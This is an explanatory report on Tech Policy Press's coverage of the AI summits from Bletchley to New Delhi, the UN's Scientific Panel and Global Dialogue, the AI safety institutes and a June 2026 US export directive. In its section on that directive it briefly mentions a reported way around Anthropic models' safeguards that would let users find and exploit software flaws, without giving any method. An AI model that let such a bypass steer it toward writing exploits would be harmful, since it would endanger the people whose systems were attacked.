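# Tech Policy Press on the international AI summits and global AI governance

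## What is Tech Policy Press, and which international AI meetings does it cover?

Tech Policy Press is a nonprofit online publication about technology and democracy. Among other subjects, it covers governments' efforts to agree on how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have pursued this mainly through a series of summits and a separate process inside the United Nations. The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and have since been held in other countries. Most of the outlet's articles on the summits and the UN process are opinion pieces, and most are by outside authors.

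### The outlet and its funders

Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded Tech Policy Press. According to its *About Us* page, its initial funding came mainly from the founders and small individual donations. It began in Texas as Protego Press, and the MacArthur Foundation's grant page, *Tech Policy Press*, gives 2020 as the founding year. Hendrix, who previously ran NYC Media Lab and spent over a decade at The Economist, is chief executive and editor, and Jones chairs the board. Solana Larsen is managing editor and Ramsha Jahangir is deputy editor. Dean Jackson, Amber Sinha and Mark Scott are contributing editors; Sinha writes regularly on India and Scott on Europe.

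The editors do not claim to be neutral. They describe their aim as advancing "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy", and they list concentration of power first among their concerns. The outlet's articles on AI summits repeatedly charge that companies and a few governments set the agenda, which is the kind of argument editors with these aims would look for. The charge may still be right, but its frequency on the site is weak evidence of how widely people hold it elsewhere.

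Foundations now supply most of the grants that the outlet discloses. For 2025, it lists Reset.tech, the MacArthur, Knight and Ford foundations, the Omidyar Network, and a charitable donation from the search company DuckDuckGo. It gives names and years but not amounts, though some donors publish theirs. MacArthur awarded $300,000 over two years in 2024 and $600,000 over three years in 2026, the second grant for general operations as the outlet "continues to grow its work on artificial intelligence". The Ford Foundation approved $150,000 in July 2024, listed under the outlet's old name, *Protego Press*. Tech Policy Press says that donors have no part in its editorial decisions, and that it occasionally runs work by people whose organisations share a funder with it.

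One such overlap came up in July 2026, when Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, questioned the independence of a UN body that counts the Omidyar Network Fund among its donors. The editors added a note below the article disclosing that Tech Policy Press has also received grants from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Tech Policy Press's funding list dates those grants to 2022, for research on encrypted messaging apps, and 2025. The note didn't give the amounts, an omission for which the article had criticised the UN body. It counts in the editors' favour that they published the criticism and disclosed the shared funder, but a single article can't show how money affects a publication over several years.

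### Who writes, and what a Perspective can show

Hendrix and his colleagues publish news reports, analysis, signed opinion pieces called Perspectives, a podcast, and a weekly newsletter in which Hendrix summarises the week's articles. Tech Policy Press' *Contributor Guidelines* describes analysis as "context-focused" and "evidence-based" writing that helps readers understand a policy debate, a bill or a piece of research. In a Perspective, the author states what should or should not happen and what someone could do about it.

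Some of the writers are fellows. *Call for Applications* (Jahangir, 2026) counts 25 fellows from 11 countries since 2023. Each receives a $10,000 stipend for a part-time year and must write at least one piece a month for the site. *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the editors chose ten people from more than 2,200 applicants for the 2026 cohort. Several are working journalists. Others are advocates, such as Apar Gupta, the lawyer who founded India's Internet Freedom Foundation, and Jake Laperruque, who works on surveillance at the Center for Democracy & Technology in the United States.

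Tech Policy Press does not pay ordinary contributors. They submit a finished draft, usually of 800 to 1,500 words, and must disclose any affiliation or funding relevant to the subject. The editors alone decide what to publish, and they receive far more submissions than they can use. According to the guidelines, a piece reflects the views of its author, not necessarily those of the outlet, its board or its staff.

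A Perspective is evidence of what its author thinks and what the editors considered worth publishing, but it is poor evidence of Tech Policy Press's editorial position. Even a run of similar pieces doesn't establish that position, since nobody outside sees the rejected drafts. Because contributors are unpaid, they are also probably more likely to be people who already draw a salary from a university, think tank or advocacy group.

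The editors' influence is easier to see in the choice of topics. In *Countering Authoritarianism and the Rise of AI Dictatorships*, a May 2026 newsletter, Hendrix (2026) invited contributions on two topics in the news: possible talks between the US and China on AI risk, and a US government plan to review advanced models before release. The same issue included summaries of a piece by Adriana Abdenur, who argued that AI safety in Brazil starts with everyday harms, and one by Eli Lehrer, president of the R Street Institute, who argued that AI will not make human creativity obsolete.

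Tech Policy Press listed 14 items between 26 June and 1 July 2026, in the days before the UN's July AI meeting in Geneva. Nine were Perspectives, and four of those had the UN or Geneva in the headline. One author wanted the meeting to base AI governance on free expression, while another thought the world didn't need one more UN declaration. The editors clearly thought the meeting mattered, but it is much harder to tell what they hoped would come of it.

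### The four summits

The United Kingdom convened the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its fairly narrow purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to find next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. According to the UK government (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union backed the resulting Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

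In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories accepted that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that the firms building them had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The countries promised less themselves, agreeing to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and write policies to match, though each could take its own approach. The more durable results of those weeks were an AI Safety Institute, a public body to test advanced models and study their risks, and a scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government announced both in a statement to Parliament.

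South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, China Daily reported. Each session produced its own text with its own signatories, which is why figures for Seoul vary so much. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not on that list. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministers' text, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

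The Seoul summit mostly continued the work begun at Bletchley. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the governments agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes. They also agreed to support further editions of the scientific report. But the declaration's title added "innovative" and "inclusive" to "safe", and by the next summit the emphasis had shifted much further away from safety.

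France and India co-hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, whose priorities include access for poorer countries, avoiding market concentration, the future of work and AI's energy use. The summit's concrete products included a platform to support AI projects in the public interest and an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, on AI's energy use. One short paragraph of the statement covers safety. In it, the signatories commend the earlier summits and promise more work on information integrity and transparency.

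The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, while China signed it. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the two refusals, which seem to have had little in common. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough into the harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. US Vice President JD Vance had already told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

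Counts of the Paris signatories differ. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60. CSIS counted 61, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, a trade-press report, gives 64. Late signatures are the most likely explanation.

India hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the summit lasted five days and was the first in the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The New Delhi Declaration is dated 19 February. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include the US, the UK, China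 and Russia. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, gave a total of 91 the following month, but the ministry's list is the better source because it names every endorser.

The number of signatories rose from 29 at Bletchley to 92 in New Delhi, but the texts suggest that this was not steady progress towards agreement. In New Delhi the endorsers mostly "take note" of voluntary schemes, such as a charter on wider access to AI resources and a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems. On security they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The words "frontier" and "risk", which recur throughout the Bletchley Declaration, do not appear in the New Delhi text. A government gives up very little by endorsing such a document, which probably partly explains why the United States could sign in 2026 after refusing in 2025. It may also have helped that the Paris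 signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to two new UN bodies on AI, whereas the New Delhi declaration does not mention the UN and refers twice to respect for national sovereignty or national laws.

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape the programme as the Swiss government's delegate. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

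### The UN track and the OECD

The UN's work on AI is separate from the summits. It began with an advisory body in 2023 and continued with the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement of September 2024 on digital cooperation and AI (McNeil, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*). Two standing bodies followed. The UN Scientific Panel consists of 40 experts who assess evidence for governments, and the Global Dialogue is a recurring meeting on AI governance that first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member state has a place in this process, whereas a summit host decides whom to invite. The UN bodies also have continuing tasks from the member states, while each summit host picks a new theme and drafts a new text. Neither the UN process nor the summits produce binding rules.

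Readers are likely to confuse the two Geneva meetings. The UN held the one in July 2026, and the one in June 2027 is part of the summit series.

A third forum, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is older than either track. It is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris with about forty members, mostly wealthy democracies. Its staff collect statistics, compare national policies and help governments draft common standards, most of which have no legal force and rely on peer pressure. The OECD's 2019 AI Principles were the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the signatories in Paris listed the organisation's work among the existing efforts they meant to build on. Because its members are similar, the OECD can usually reach agreement faster than the whole UN membership can, but it has a weaker claim to speak for countries outside it, such as China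 and India.

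## Who did its authors say set the agenda at the AI summits?

Tech Policy Press's authors mostly say that technology companies set the agenda, helped by host governments that wanted their investment. They tend not to separate three claims: that companies had too large a share of the places, that companies shaped what governments agreed, and that a focus on frontier AI itself benefits the firms that build it. The evidence is fairly good for over-representation, thin for influence on the agreed texts, and mixed on who gains from the focus on frontier AI.

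### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The outlet's later articles discuss the first two summits briefly and without much warmth. Burns (2025), in *The Paris AI Action Summit*, writes that they "seemed elite affairs", and takes his description of the guests (senior officials, key industry figures and academics) from the South Korean organisers' website. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, write that few civil society groups took part at Bletchley. Sinha (2026), in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, writes that in 2023 people hoped for something like the UN climate conferences, where countries negotiate by consensus and build on earlier commitments each time.

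Campaigners made the charge far more forcefully in 2023. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations complained in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the event would be a closed shop dominated by big tech firms, Computer Weekly reported. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that the government's involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited".

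A few critics did attend. On the first day they published a joint statement, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which asked governments to regulate harms that were already well established. Their examples included software that influences workers' pay, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometric checks on migrants. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, they warned that they were "a limited few" and could not speak for everyone the technology affects. They also objected to treating a narrow part of the AI industry as the main experts on AI. On the second day, the institute's director, Amba Kak, warned ministers and company executives that a handful of private firms were at risk of becoming still more dominant (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023).

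The British government described the summit differently. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of its consultations beforehand, it thanked civil society and academics as well as business leaders and said their views had helped shape the discussions. It also called the summit's debate "broad and inclusive". The attendees' account is better evidence about invitations, because admitting how few of them were there weakened their own claim to represent anyone. But the summit wasn't entirely closed to critics, since Kak was allowed to speak in front of company executives.

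### Paris

Two weeks before the Paris summit, Max von Thun and Michelle Nie argued in *The Paris AI Action Summit* that the summit would fail unless it dealt with the dominance of the largest technology companies. (Burns's article has the same main title.) Von Thun is Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and Nie is a fellow there.

Von Thun and Nie argued that a few large companies control much of what is needed to build and sell AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the cloud computing market, they wrote, while Nvidia and TSMC have monopolies over the design and manufacture of advanced AI chips. Large technology companies also own most of the phones, browsers and search engines people use to reach AI systems, and governments are moving their services onto the same companies' clouds. Governments then let these companies help write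 the rules, according to von Thun and Nie, for instance by including them in the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI and taking their advice on France's national strategy.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the big companies have "actual or de facto control" over most leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Mistral. Google owns DeepMind, but the other three have taken money or computing power from larger firms, which gives those firms leverage but not control. The article also came out before the summit, so it could only give reasons to expect company influence there.

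Burns, a fellow at the outlet, was just as suspicious of the companies, but he suggested judging the summit by whether it helped to implement the Global Digital Compact, as its French organisers had pledged. He noted some encouraging signs, including a planned workshop on the Compact with a dozen international organisations and a debate on a scientific council. He also warned that success at such meetings is often visible only to diplomats.

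Paris gets a modest pass on Burns's test because the signatories backed the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and both now exist. It is hard to give the summit much credit, though, since the Compact had already called for both bodies and UN members would have had to negotiate them anyway. The United States, whose support would have mattered most, did not join the endorsement, and the New Delhi declaration did not keep the link to the UN. Burns also predicted that the large companies would probably come out of Paris more powerful, but he gave no way to measure that.

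Attendees were disappointed for different reasons. Kak and Myers West, delegates for the AI Now Institute, wrote that industry and governments were setting the terms in closed conversations outside the summit. Those who cared most about dangerous AI felt shut out too. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, said participants had to present their work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, while President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained of endless promotion of Mistral and other French start-ups, and pointed out that a former French digital minister, Cédric O, had co-founded Mistral. On this account, Mistral gained more from the programme than any of the American giants did.

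### New Delhi

The outlet's criticism of the New Delhi summit is more detailed. Gupta (2026), in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, drew on an analysis of the 793 public events in the programme. Central and state government bodies were involved in organising about 40 per cent of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 per cent, which left about a quarter for everyone else. Chief executives had their own roundtable and a prominent place at the leaders' plenary, while Gupta found no comparable forum for unions or human rights defenders. He also did a rough keyword search and found that "innovation" and "growth" were very common, while "surveillance", "bias" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the main sessions. The count of organisers is more useful evidence than the keyword search, because titles are a poor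 guide to what speakers say.

Sinha criticizes the Indian government's use of the word "democratization", which it had made a theme of the summit. He argues that a democratic approach to AI would have to address the inequalities between rich and poor countries, large and small companies, companies and consumers, and states and citizens. India chose one narrow part of this, better access to data and computing infrastructure for domestic companies, and combined it with very light regulation. He considers both the Paris and New Delhi summits essentially trade events. By that standard India did well, with large investments already announced and more than $200 billion expected over two years. But he thinks it gave up a chance to lead other mid-sized powers in pooling resources against American and Chinese dominance.

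Sinha relies on an analysis by Gupta's Internet Freedom Foundation for the programme, so the two articles probably use the same count. Both appeared before India published the declaration, so neither could assess it, but Sinha was right to doubt that it would contain firm commitments.

Hickok and colleagues, writing a month afterwards, give India more credit. The government set up working groups, accredited events run by outside organisations and opened the summit to the public. The authors' own side event drew more than 400 people. Yet they describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but seldom let it help set the agenda or make decisions. Civil society could not attend on the day the prime minister addressed heads of state and senior executives.

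Their remedies are mostly procedural. The summit series has no secretariat, no open process for choosing hosts and no agenda that lasts longer than a year, so groups with little money find out late what they need to prepare for. Nobody checks whether governments and companies kept the promises they made at the previous summit. The authors want a governing framework to fix these problems. They also want a standard way to collect outside contributions and show what became of them, modelled on long-running UN internet forums. Under their proposals, officials, companies and civil society would deliberate together in "mingled tracks", and participants from poorer countries would get dedicated help to reach Geneva in 2027.

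The authors work for the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and human rights groups, and for a research centre at National Law University Delhi. Both organisations would gain if groups like them had a larger role. Still, the proposal to track commitments seems right whoever makes it, and it would cost very little. Host governments might not accept a secretariat, since being free to choose the theme and the guests is probably a large part of why they want to host.

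Indian officials reject the idea that democratisation was empty. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* reports the view of two of them, Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, that wider access to computing power and data lets developing countries become "AI makers" instead of "AI takers". This is a serious answer for a country with few data centres, though it doesn't address Sinha's point about citizens' rights. Harvard's Ash Center observed that governments readily invoke diffusion but struggle to define it. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), an attendee's account, found nothing unusual in a host government seeking deals, and reported that almost everyone there agreed that a few dominant companies must not control AI. Mozilla competes with some of those companies, but its account suggests that even if they controlled the agenda in New Delhi, they did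 not control what people said there.

### How much influence did companies have?

Gupta's figures and the attendees' account of Bletchley both suggest that companies were over-represented, but neither establishes what a fair share would be. In New Delhi, government bodies organised more of the programme than companies did, and Gupta names the government first among those with the power to set the agenda.

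It is much harder to show that companies changed what governments agreed. The most systematic attempt comes from outside Tech Policy Press. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied "capture", which is when public bodies come to act in the interest of companies instead of the public. They listed 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying and officials moving into industry jobs, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

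That figure is weak evidence about the summits. Birhane and colleagues took 75 of the 100 articles from Reuters coverage around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris meetings and the EU's negotiations over its AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection of articles chosen for being about capture, which researchers had shared in a private forum. Many of the instances concern alleged breaches of copyright or privacy law, which have no obvious connection to a summit declaration. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Two people coded each article. Before discussing their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and no mechanism in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether it changed any regulation.

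Better evidence of company influence would come from comparing successive drafts of a declaration with what companies had asked for. Without that evidence, a simpler explanation for much of what the critics describe is that Macron and Narendra Modi wanted investment and designed summits to attract it. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports that political leaders in Paris, including Vance, Macron and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, attacked red tape alongside AI developers. Companies may have persuaded them, but governments competing for the same data centres needed little persuading. Sinha's account fits this reading best, since in it India's government makes the choices.

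The argument that a focus on frontier AI serves companies has two versions. The first is that warnings about catastrophe justify expensive rules that only rich firms can meet. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found this suspicion in a report by France's government-appointed AI commission, whose leader later organised the Paris summit. eTrade for all reports that Vance made a similar point at that summit when he questioned whether safety rules requested by a "massive incumbent" would benefit the public or the incumbent. The second version is that distant dangers distract from present ones. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an article on the University of Southampton's website, suggests that it is easier to unite 27 countries around vague long-term risks than around disinformation or copyright, and that focusing on those long-term risks is better for share prices.

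Both versions are plausible, but there are several reasons to doubt them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally wary of technology regulation, complained that Britain had put existential risk high on the Bletchley agenda and had invited two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. The Future of Life Institute had called earlier that year for a pause in training the most powerful models, which an ally of the companies would be unlikely to want. The writer Chace dismissed as "risible" the idea that technology executives promote existential risk as a diversion, though he offered little evidence. The declaration was also broader than critics had feared. Jack Stilgoe, an academic at University College London who had criticised the attention to existential risk, said he was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks in it, according to The Oxford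 Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*.

This argument fits the Paris summit least well, because the organisers largely dropped frontier risk and critics still found the summit at least as friendly to industry as earlier ones. Perhaps companies gain from talk of safety in one year and of innovation in another. But if any agenda would count as the companies' agenda, no one can use the charge to choose an agenda.

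Defenders of the early summits point to their results. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, conceded in Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Bletchley was easy to mock, but argued that it had moved the world forward on AI safety. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* singled out China's participation, which gave rival powers a common language for discussing shared risks. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* judged that the second meeting had succeeded in its more limited aim of keeping up the momentum. These results don't answer the complaint about who was invited, but they do suggest that a summit with a poor guest list can still produce something useful, the main example being the AI safety institutes.

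### The AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. In *From Safety to Innovation*, Iyer (2024) explained the institutes to Tech Policy Press readers by summarising a report by the researchers Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest. Besides testing models, the institutes help develop standards and connect governments with companies and academics. Unlike the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, they have very little power to regulate.

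Iyer, then on the outlet's staff, also described the institutes' central difficulty. An institute can't test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access, so it needs to stay on good terms with the companies it judges, and critics fear that this will compromise its independence. The British government's case, made in PoliticsHome before Bletchley, was that the alternative is worse, because companies would then "mark their own homework". This is a strong argument for involving companies when governments arrange testing, but it doesn't justify leaving unions out or giving chief executives their own roundtable. A legal right of access would ease the problem by making the institutes less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

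The leaders who signed the Seoul Declaration also signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which the Prime Minister of Canada has published. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* lists the initial members of the network that grew out of it as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not initial members, while Kenya, the only African member, had not signed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) adopted its mission statement in San Francisco on 21 November 2024.

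Within seven months, neither founding institute still had "safety" in its name. Two days after the Paris summit, Axios (2025) reported that Britain would rename its institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page presents this change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

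Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued in Tech Policy Press, in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, that the name change put speed ahead of scrutiny. They see security as covering problems that are easy to measure, and safety as also including long-term and catastrophic risks. In the 10,068 public comments they analysed on the Trump administration's AI plan, close to 94 per cent of civil society respondents stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while a minority of submissions from big technology companies, 41 per cent, favoured faster development with fewer rules.

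They also report that in March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to remake the institute as a "front door" to the government for AI companies. Three months later the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" within government. This sequence comes closer to showing company influence on an outcome than anything the outlet's authors found at the summits, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's request caused the decision.

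Some people who want AI safeguards were alarmed, but MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted its president, Brad Carson, welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". CAISI stayed within the same standards agency and kept the job of evaluating models.

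## What did it publish on the UN's attempt to govern AI?

Tech Policy Press's authors were kinder to the UN than to the AI summits. Nearly all of them wanted its work on AI to succeed, usually because every country has a seat there. Their main complaint, which good evidence supports, was that the UN consulted many people but left the decisions to governments. They disagree about what it should have done instead, and some of their suggestions would require powers the UN doesn't have.

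### From the Compact to the Global Dialogue

The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 has five objectives, the last of which is better international governance of AI. The others concern internet access, the digital economy, human rights online and the governance of data. The text faced a last-minute challenge, which the Republic of the Congo moved to set aside. Seven countries, including Russia and Iran, voted against the motion and 15, including China, abstained, according to Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation. Members then adopted the Compact by consensus.

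*Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024) collects responses from seven people, several of whom were lukewarm. Alison Gillwald, who runs the think tank Research ICT Africa, thought negotiators had badly weakened the commitments on equity, but said that reaching any agreement was perhaps a triumph. Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which scores companies on their social impact, counted ten requests to technology companies in the text. He liked most of them but distrusted the one asking the industry to help write the rules for its own accountability. Lauren Compere, an investor, shared that worry but expected the Compact to help shareholders put pressure on companies.

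Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist then at the Atlantic Council, was the most critical. He called the text weak and vague and expected its new UN bodies to strain the arrangement under which engineers, companies and civil society share in running the internet. He made much the same criticism after the Geneva meeting two years later, so he had formed at least part of that view beforehand.

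The new bodies included the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the UN's advisory body had recommended. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and the General Assembly approved the result by consensus in August 2025. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, welcomed the agreement but noted that in eight months governments had invited outside groups only twice, for a couple of hours each time.

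The Dialogue has few powers, partly because of US opposition. The day before its launch in September 2025, the White House's Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Some civil society groups also opposed a stronger forum. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) argued that states should not use the Dialogue to negotiate further regulation, because other UN bodies were already working on it. The groups may also have feared what governments would agree among themselves. It is a little unfair to blame only the UN for a meeting that produced mostly talk.

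Others thought the Dialogue should hear from the public directly. In *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, Davies and Colom (2025) proposed a permanent mechanism for this, drawing on experiments at the UN climate conferences. For example, citizens could hold local discussions that feed into the meeting, or attend it as rapporteurs. Davies and Colom thought technology companies might help pay for this, but admitted that the companies could then co-opt the process.

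### Advice before Geneva

In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) of AI Safety Asia, a non-governmental organisation, recommended that the first session end with a short list of workstreams, named people from different regions to look after them, a reporting cycle and a formal route for outside evidence. They drew partly on the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members take turns answering for their human rights records.

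They also wanted the UN to treat training as the foundation of AI governance, because a government without its own experts can't negotiate confidently with a model's developer. They proposed a standing workstream on catastrophic risk that could commission independent technical assessments. Without one, they argued, developing countries would get their ideas of risk from the leading AI companies and institutions in rich countries.

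Geneva seems to have fallen well short of this. There was some movement on training. António Guterres said in his opening speech (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*) that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a training and cooperation network, and he promised to recommend a global fund for skills, data and computing power. But neither the telecommunication agency ITU's summary of the week, *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), nor the Brookings Institution's account, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), mentions workstreams or a reporting cycle. According to participants in a Brookings discussion, UN members have authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The forum may not exist after that,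 which makes a reporting cycle hard to set up.

In *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, Komaitis (2026) focused more on geopolitics than on procedure. He warned delegates against three temptations: avoiding the subject of security, because governments would discuss it elsewhere; discussing nothing else, which would turn the meeting into a negotiation between rival blocs; and treating the Global South as territory for the United States and China to win. Many developing countries, he wrote, have different questions, such as where they will get computing power and whether AI models will handle their languages. He didn't expect consensus, and would count the meeting a success if governments stayed willing to talk, a low standard that Geneva met.

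### The June 2026 export-control directive

Komaitis's example of why security mattered was only days old. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

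The government was reportedly worried about a way around the models' safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that officials had sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. The legal theory was also new, because the department had for years advised companies that using software remotely over the cloud was not an export,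 and it now treated access to a model as one. On 26 June it let selected partners use Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). Komaitis's article came out the same day.

The episode supports his point that security decisions taken in one capital can affect AI users everywhere. It is less clear what the Dialogue could have done about it. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had noted that military AI was outside the Dialogue's remit, and that it was uncertain how delegates would treat technology with both civilian and military uses. Fable was a commercial product, so they could probably have discussed it, but the directive lasted 18 days and the Dialogue meets once a year.

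### The AI for Good Global Commission

Rebecca Finlay defended the UN's role the day after Komaitis's article appeared. She runs the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies, and she disclosed that she was co-leading the Dialogue's session on safety. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) contrasted the UN with the June summit of the G7 group of rich democracies, where heads of government met technology executives while the rest of the world looked on. She wanted the Geneva meeting to connect the scientific reports on AI safety, link the national AI safety institutes to the Scientific Panel, and fund open research.

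These are sensible proposals, but her main historical comparison fits poorly. She credits the UN's aviation agency, founded in 1944, with replacing a patchwork of national rules and helping to make flying safe. That agency is based on a binding treaty, and airlines had an obvious reason to want the same rules at both ends of a flight.

Her contrast with the G7 also soon became outdated. On the day her article appeared, Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) reported that the ITU was about to bring technology executives and heads of state together in a body of its own. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, chair the AI for Good Global Commission. Of the 44 founding members listed by IT Edge News, 28 come from companies or an industry association, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark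 of Anthropic. Eight represent national governments, two come from nonprofits, and nobody is there as a university academic.

In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported for Tech Policy Press on the launch and on an open letter protesting about the membership. In that letter, ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), more than 45 organisations and individuals asked for independent civil society and academic members, and asked how the Commission's work would relate to the Dialogue's. Stokel-Walker once mistakenly calls Bogdan-Martin the UN Secretary-General, which is Guterres's job.

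The ITU, by contrast, describes the AI for Good Global Commission as "multistakeholder" on its web page *About the Commission* and lists civil society among those taking part. This is true only in a limited sense, since just two of the 44 members are nonprofits, though the ITU has since said that new Commissioners are set to join.

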